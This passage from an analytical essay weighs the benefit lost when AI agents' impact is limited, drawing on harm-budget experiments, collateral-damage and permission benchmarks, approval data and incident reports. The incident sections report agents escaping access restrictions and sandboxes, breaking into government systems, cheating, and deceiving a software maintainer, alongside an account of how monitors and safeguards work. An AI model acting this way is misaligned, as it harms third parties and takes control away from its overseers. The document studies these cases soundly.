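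The guarantee doesn't limit how bad a single harm can be. The loss can't exceed 1, so turning the Earth into paperclips counts no more than sending a damaging email. In the office example, λ rises only after the agent has done the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. Even with a target of zero, λ̄ = 1 and λ starting at 0, the agent could take ten harmful steps before λ reached the threshold. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

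The benefit lost under this method depends on how well the overseers recognise harm. Suppose no action gains more than 5 over the default. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 10, a weight λ of 0.5 is enough to block them all. If the overseers hardly notice one harmful action, so that its penalty is only 1, λ may have to reach 5. The agent would then also give up a harmless action with a gain of 5 and a penalty of 2, which it would have taken at any λ below 2.5.

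### Reward and violations in two games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of interactive stories that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The player picks from a few actions at each step and earns points for achieving objectives. The benchmark labels 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, theft and killing.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five overseers were copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each assigned one ethical question, such as harm or honesty. The default was whichever action had the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations the agent could have avoided. Each result is an average of ten runs of 100 steps. The last column compares each row with the one above it. It shows how much reward the agent lost for each percentage point of violations avoided, as a share of the reward it earned with no limit.

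| Game | Target rate | Violation rate | Reward | Share of reward kept | Reward lost per point avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 | 100% | – |
| | 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 103% | none |
| | 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 91% | 6.7% |
| | 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 73% | 3.7% |
| | Always default | 0% | 35.0 | 65% | 1.3% |
| *Pendragon Rising* | No limit | 30.0% | 435.0 | 100% | – |
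| | 15% | 12.0% | 343.3 | 79% | 1.2% |
| | 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 | 76% | 0.7% |
| | 5% | 6.1% | 316.2 | 73% | 1.8% |
| | Always default | 0% | 250.0 | 57% | 2.5% |

The reward lost with each further cut in violations doesn't rise steadily in either game. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest limit avoids about 40% of the violations with no loss of reward, the next cut loses a lot, and later cuts lose less. But rewards varied a lot between runs, and some cuts are only about two points wide, so grouping the tighter settings gives a more reliable comparison. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the first cut loses no reward, while going from the 15% target to no violations loses 3.0% of the reward per point. In *Pendragon Rising*, the first cut loses 1.2% per point, and going from the 15% target to no violations loses 1.8%. Both games therefore suggest that avoiding the first violations loses less reward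 per point than avoiding the rest.

The right target differs between the games. An owner willing to give up 1.5% of the reward to avoid one point of violations would do best with the 15% target in *Hero of Kendrickstone* and the 10% target in *Pendragon Rising*.

Even an agent that always took the default, which was the most ethical action, kept 57% to 65% of the reward, whereas agents in the grid worlds and SafeLife often stopped working under a tight limit. The results differ because the most ethical action still moves the story along. An agent whose default is to do nothing would lose more of the reward.

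The violation counts have weaknesses too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both acted as the agent and counted the violations, so it could miss the same violations in both roles. A killing and a trespass each count as one violation. The runs also began with λ at 0, so the agent had no limit until it had done some harm. With a 5% target, the violation rate was still slightly above the target after 100 steps in both games.

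Overman and Bayati compared adjusting λ with keeping it fixed in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions caused harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjusted version earned 13% more reward because it was more cautious in summer and less so in winter. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many, so the adjusted version did not necessarily harm fewer animals. In a pair of short demonstrations, one in each season, its total harm was 116, compared with 107 for the fixed λ.

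### Counting changes nobody asked for

In everyday computer work, nobody has labelled the harms in advance. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a run in which an agent does unintended damage while completing a harmless request. A test of task completion alone would count such a run as an ordinary success.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures collateral damage in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. For each task, the benchmark lists the changes that the request authorises and counts any other change as collateral damage. If the user asks to cancel one meeting and the agent cancels the whole series, the agent has completed the task but also caused collateral damage.

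Across 11 language models, 89.2% of runs met the goal and 15.2% caused collateral damage. Both figures include 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description. On these tasks, the agent should ask the user which one they mean, so any change it makes counts as damage and the goal always counts as met. Agents went ahead without asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. On the other 156 tasks, about 86% of runs met the goal and 8.4% caused damage.

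Some models caused damage much less often than others while completing about as many tasks. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and caused damage in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% and caused damage in 23.9%. Switching from DeepSeek V3.2 to GPT-5.4 would therefore avoid more than two-thirds of the damaging runs without lowering the completion rate. There may be a trade-off between completing tasks and avoiding damage among the better models. Gemini 3.1 Pro caused damage least often, in 5.5% of runs, but met the goal in only 85.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash had the highest completion rate, 95.5%, but caused damage in 12.4% of runs.

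This count ignores severity, so an unwanted comment on an internal ticket counts the same as an unwanted email to a client. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sorts unintended changes by kind, such as deleting a file, altering network settings or messaging the wrong person, but this sorting doesn't produce a single number that a designer could limit.

Human ratings could supply one. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to judge plans for repairing damage that an agent had done to a computer system. The raters scored each plan on eight five-point scales, including one for how well it avoided creating new harms. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An impact limit based on such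 ratings would depend heavily on who gave them.

Counting an agent's changes can also mislead. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares agents with a full command line to agents with a narrower set of tools. The command-line agents attempted 3.30 changes per task and the others 1.23. But much of the difference came from repeated attempts at the same change, and the platform refused 31% of the command-line agents' attempts, compared with 2% of the others'. Changes unrelated to the task were rare. A cap on attempts would mostly have blocked retries.

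### Narrower permissions

Owners usually limit an agent by restricting its permissions, which works like a crude cap because each restriction forbids a whole class of actions.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also holds the only copy of some passwords. One product, OpenHands, asks before continuing, while the other three are more permissive. The table shows how often an agent did more than the request authorised, with each of three language models, and how often each product completed the task.

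| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The most restrained product also completed the most tasks, so this comparison shows no sign of a trade-off. But the products differ in more than their permissions, and the overreach figures for OpenHands exclude runs that timed out. If its completion rate also excludes them, the comparison overstates how well OpenHands did. The completion rate also doesn't account for the time an owner spends answering questions.

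Telling the agent what it may touch is a kind of limit that sacrifices less benefit. In 76 of the scenarios, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code the same request with and without a statement of its authorised scope. The statement reduced the rate of overreach from between 16% and 21% to between 0% and 4%, depending on the language model. In the full benchmark, where many other details of the tasks also varied, it reduced the rate with GLM-4.6 by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.1 in the 76 scenarios.

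An agent may also choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines excess authority relative to the task, so the same command can be excessive for one request and necessary for another. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes an instruction for agents to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and, if it fails, to try others at the same permission level before moving to a higher one.

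*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested a similar instruction, along with labels showing how much power each tool has, on eight models in 544 scenarios. The labels alone reduced how often models chose overpowered tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate. With both the labels and the instruction, seven of the eight models completed more scenarios without using a risky tool. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed this way rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Here the restriction increased the useful work done safely, because the agents had often been using powerful tools they didn't need.

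People are not always good at setting these limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved every action individually, another had a language model review actions, and a third wrote rules in advance. All three groups let most of the required actions through, but the group that wrote rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for individual approval and 54% for the language model's review.

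The rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11. But 114 of the 140 rules required the agent to ask each time, and people then approved most of its requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

### Why restricted agents fail

Restricting an agent unavoidably loses some benefit, because some tasks require a forbidden permission. The rest of the loss comes from tasks that the agent could have completed within its limits. *AgentBoundary* (2026) makes this distinction by counting a refusal as over-refusal only if the agent had a permitted next action that could still have led to completing the task.

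Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, applied a similar test to 12 coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 89 command-line tasks. They ran every task with no restrictions, then without administrator rights, and then under a strict policy that also limited network access and made most of the file system read-only. Before judging the agents, they checked which tasks could still be solved under the strict policy and found that 82 could.

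Under the strict policy, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points on all 89 tasks and by 2.4 points on the 82 solvable ones. Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 18.3 points on all tasks and 13.5 on the solvable ones. Tasks that needed a forbidden permission accounted for roughly 70% of Grok 4.5's loss and about a third of Claude Sonnet 5's, after adjusting for the different numbers of tasks. The next table shows results on the solvable tasks, averaged over all 12 agents.

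| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Only about 4% of the extra failures came from agents giving up early, although an agent can be too cautious without stopping early. Most were on 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strict policy but which could be solved another way. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the other 50 it hardly changed. Agents often lost time on workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code because they couldn't download it. Across all 89 tasks, the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent.

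Removing administrator rights lowered the success rate by 5.6 points, and all the other restrictions together lowered it by only another 1.8, so successive restrictions did not cause progressively larger losses. An owner might therefore keep the network and file restrictions and look for a safe way to grant some administrator rights. But Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions reduced success, not how much damage they prevented, so we can't tell from their results which restrictions are worth having.

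A restriction can also block something the task requires. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that writes a set of permissions for each task. Agents using four different models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with these permissions and 45 without them. Failures often occurred because the system wrote the permissions without seeing the files and data the agent would encounter, and sometimes left out a tool the agent needed to read them. *SkillGuard* (2026), which forbids anything an agent's add-on has not declared in advance, had a similar problem. Its restrictions lowered the success rate in Codex CLI but left it unchanged in Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

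The loss can be much larger when permitted and forbidden actions look alike. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions. In simulated airline customer service, the checks made agents more successful, because a forbidden cancellation would have failed the task anyway, and blocking it let the agent try something else. In another set of tests, where legitimate work could have the same form as an attack, the checks lowered task success by up to 76 percentage points. Changing the limit can't solve this, because the checks can't distinguish legitimate work from an attack.

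Owners can avoid some of these losses by making changes reversible instead of forbidding them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that holds an agent's changes for review and lets the agent undo them. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks where a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. In the other three, the owner could still undo the changes before making them permanent. But the file system can't undo an agent's actions outside it, such as sending an email.

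## Records of deployed agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that the company's customers had built. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a person who approves actions.

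A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If a task takes 100 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks include at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Anthropic couldn't check this because it couldn't link the calls into whole tasks. It also relied on its own model, Claude, to classify each call, and some calls may have come from tests. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful, since companies want most of the emails their agents send.

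### The limits people choose

Anthropic can see whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask the user before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this default was safe but meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Many users therefore loosened the limit. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Although this resembles the gradual loosening a cautious designer would choose, it doesn't establish that the looser setting was safe, because users who had a bad experience may have quit long before their 750th session.

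Approval is also a weaker limit than it appears. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most requests concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The vendor replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

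In the experiment, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode let through 11% of the same commands, with far fewer interruptions. Auto mode allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The owner doesn't have to give up useful work for this extra safety, because auto mode is better than human approval at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

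However, Anthropic sells the product, and its evidence has gaps. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but heavy users may have been the most likely to adopt it. In real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't give the rate of harm in all sessions, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

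The useful work that such checks prevent is harder to measure. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, says its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and interrupts about 7% of chats at least once when it is in use. The reviewer examines only a small share of actions, because many commands are on a permitted list or run in a restricted workspace. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the check doesn't slow legitimate work, but showing that would require judging how many of the blocked actions were legitimate.

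Users can also respond to a tight limit by removing it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 harmful actions occur per 1,000 sessions under a strict check, 20 under a looser check, and 100 with no check. If users turn the strict check off in 25% of sessions, the average is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 100 = 28.75 harmful actions per 1,000 sessions. If they turn the looser check off in only 2% of sessions, the average is 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 21.6. The looser check then results in less harm and probably allows more work.

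### Whether more activity brings more benefit

Owners rarely record how much an agent achieves under different limits. The nearest substitute is evidence on how output changes when agents do more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

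| Stage of production | Output, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the researchers didn't calculate the effect on releases for agents that work alone, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

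Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code X and human effort H matter equally, an assumption made here for simplicity, this elasticity gives

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

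When X and H both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would add no more than 26%, because the same people still have to review it.

The benefit to the public may have grown even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps during their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefit could be larger.

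In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level. Some of that increase came from other changes at the company, so the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. One of their alternative methods found no statistically significant effect of adoption. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the researchers say their checks don't show what the extra code was worth.

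Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Part of this increase probably came from developers switching from Cursor, because the figures don't include spending on Cursor.

The company's safeguards also weakened as activity grew. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The limit on what agents could change loosened without anyone having to decide to loosen it, because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring about sudden failures but not about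 hidden defects or code that becomes hard to maintain.

Both studies suggest diminishing returns to activity, but activity is only a rough measure of impact. An agent can write a thousand lines that a reviewer rejects, or delete a customer database with one command. Commits are reversible, and code that never reaches a release changes little outside the project. The benefit per unit of impact has fallen steeply if lines of code count as impact. If only releases count, impact rose by about 30%, and the benefit per unit depends on how much good the extra releases did. Both studies also measure the effect of adopting better tools, which isn't the same as the effect of giving an existing agent more freedom.

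### When agents went beyond their task

Incident reports show what agents have done with freedom they were not meant to have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. The company had told it to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions called for a public entry, so the model got around the restrictions on outside access and published one.

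Posting to Slack would have given OpenAI everything it asked for. The benefit of publishing the method went to other contestants, whose next six record-breaking entries all cited it. In another test, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. Copying one might have earned a high score, but wouldn't have shown that the model could solve the problem.

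Some near misses at Anthropic show even more clearly that limiting an agent's impact can reduce its benefit only slightly. An agent meant to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and delete machines that were training models. Auto mode blocked both actions, and Claude then found a safer way or asked the user. A read-only role would have done the same job as the administrative one with much less impact, so even a small penalty on impact would have favoured it.

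In other cases, a limit on the agent might have left the person who set the task with a worse result. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes an OpenAI agent that was researching Australian government spending on health. When it ran into obstacles in June 2026, it logged into a government statistics service and gained access to three more government systems. The statistics service holds aggregate statistics, separately from the systems that store individual claims. An agent that stopped at the first obstacle might have produced a less complete answer. That loss would have been small compared with the trouble the intrusion caused the Australian government, which learned of it almost three months later.

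The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity trials with OpenAI and Anthropic agents. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The institute judged that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as set. A limit on impact would have lowered the agents' scores on those tasks, but researchers would have learned more from an honest report of failure than from success through unauthorised actions.

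Most of these actions brought little benefit to the people who had set the tasks, so a limit that prevented them would have lost little. But a limit on impact might not have prevented them, because publishing one contest entry or reading government statistics changes very little, and both would score low on a measure that counted altered files. The agents did wrong by acting without permission, so restricting where they could act would have been a more direct remedy, provided the restriction held.

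A limit on how long an agent keeps trying could have lost much more benefit. OpenAI says that persistence makes its long-running model useful and also gives it more opportunities to misbehave. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. If it had given up as easily as earlier models, it might never have published the contest entry, but it might not have disproved the conjecture either.

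Incident reports are a poor guide to how often overstepping is beneficial. They cover cases that alarmed somebody, so an agent that exceeded its instructions and pleased its owner is unlikely to appear in them. The rate of 10 in 122 comes from cybersecurity trials and can't be applied to office work. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, but a rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs. The organisations' losses don't appear in any record of how well the agents did their tasks.

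### What tightening has cost

OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model because of its behaviour. Staff turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. They then restored limited access. OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often. It has not published an estimate of how much research it lost to the pause or the interruptions.

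OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It failed only because the command timed out, so the low severity rating may be partly due to luck.

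A better-trained model can sometimes be both more useful and more restrained. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company still added checks that can stop suspicious activity. According to Fast Company Middle East, it acknowledged that these checks can also pause legitimate work.

The next version did not continue this progress. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI withheld the model in late September because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Improved performance without human help made the model more attractive,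 but it also made the failure to stay in scope more serious, because fewer people would have been watching the model work.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved model. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement of GPT-6.1 over GPT-6 Astra during those weeks. Nobody can measure that improvement from records of use, because the public never used GPT-6.1.

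A delay loses a fixed amount of benefit, while a permanent restriction loses more the longer the model is used. Suppose a new model would add 1 unit of benefit a week. Delaying its release by five weeks loses 5 units. Releasing it immediately with a restriction that removes a tenth of the extra benefit loses 0.1 units a week, so it takes 50 weeks to lose as much. If developers replace their models every few months, the restriction loses less benefit than the delay, but only if the model obeys it, and OpenAI had good reason to doubt that GPT-6.1 would.

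OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, after an agent in a supposedly isolated environment reached an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, and the agents now practise on a stored collection of web pages. OpenAI says that live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If OpenAI is right, this limit loses little benefit, but the company hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without access.

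Enforcing the limit has taken more resources. OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that had kept a limited connection to the internet. These connections had made the limit looser than OpenAI intended. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.
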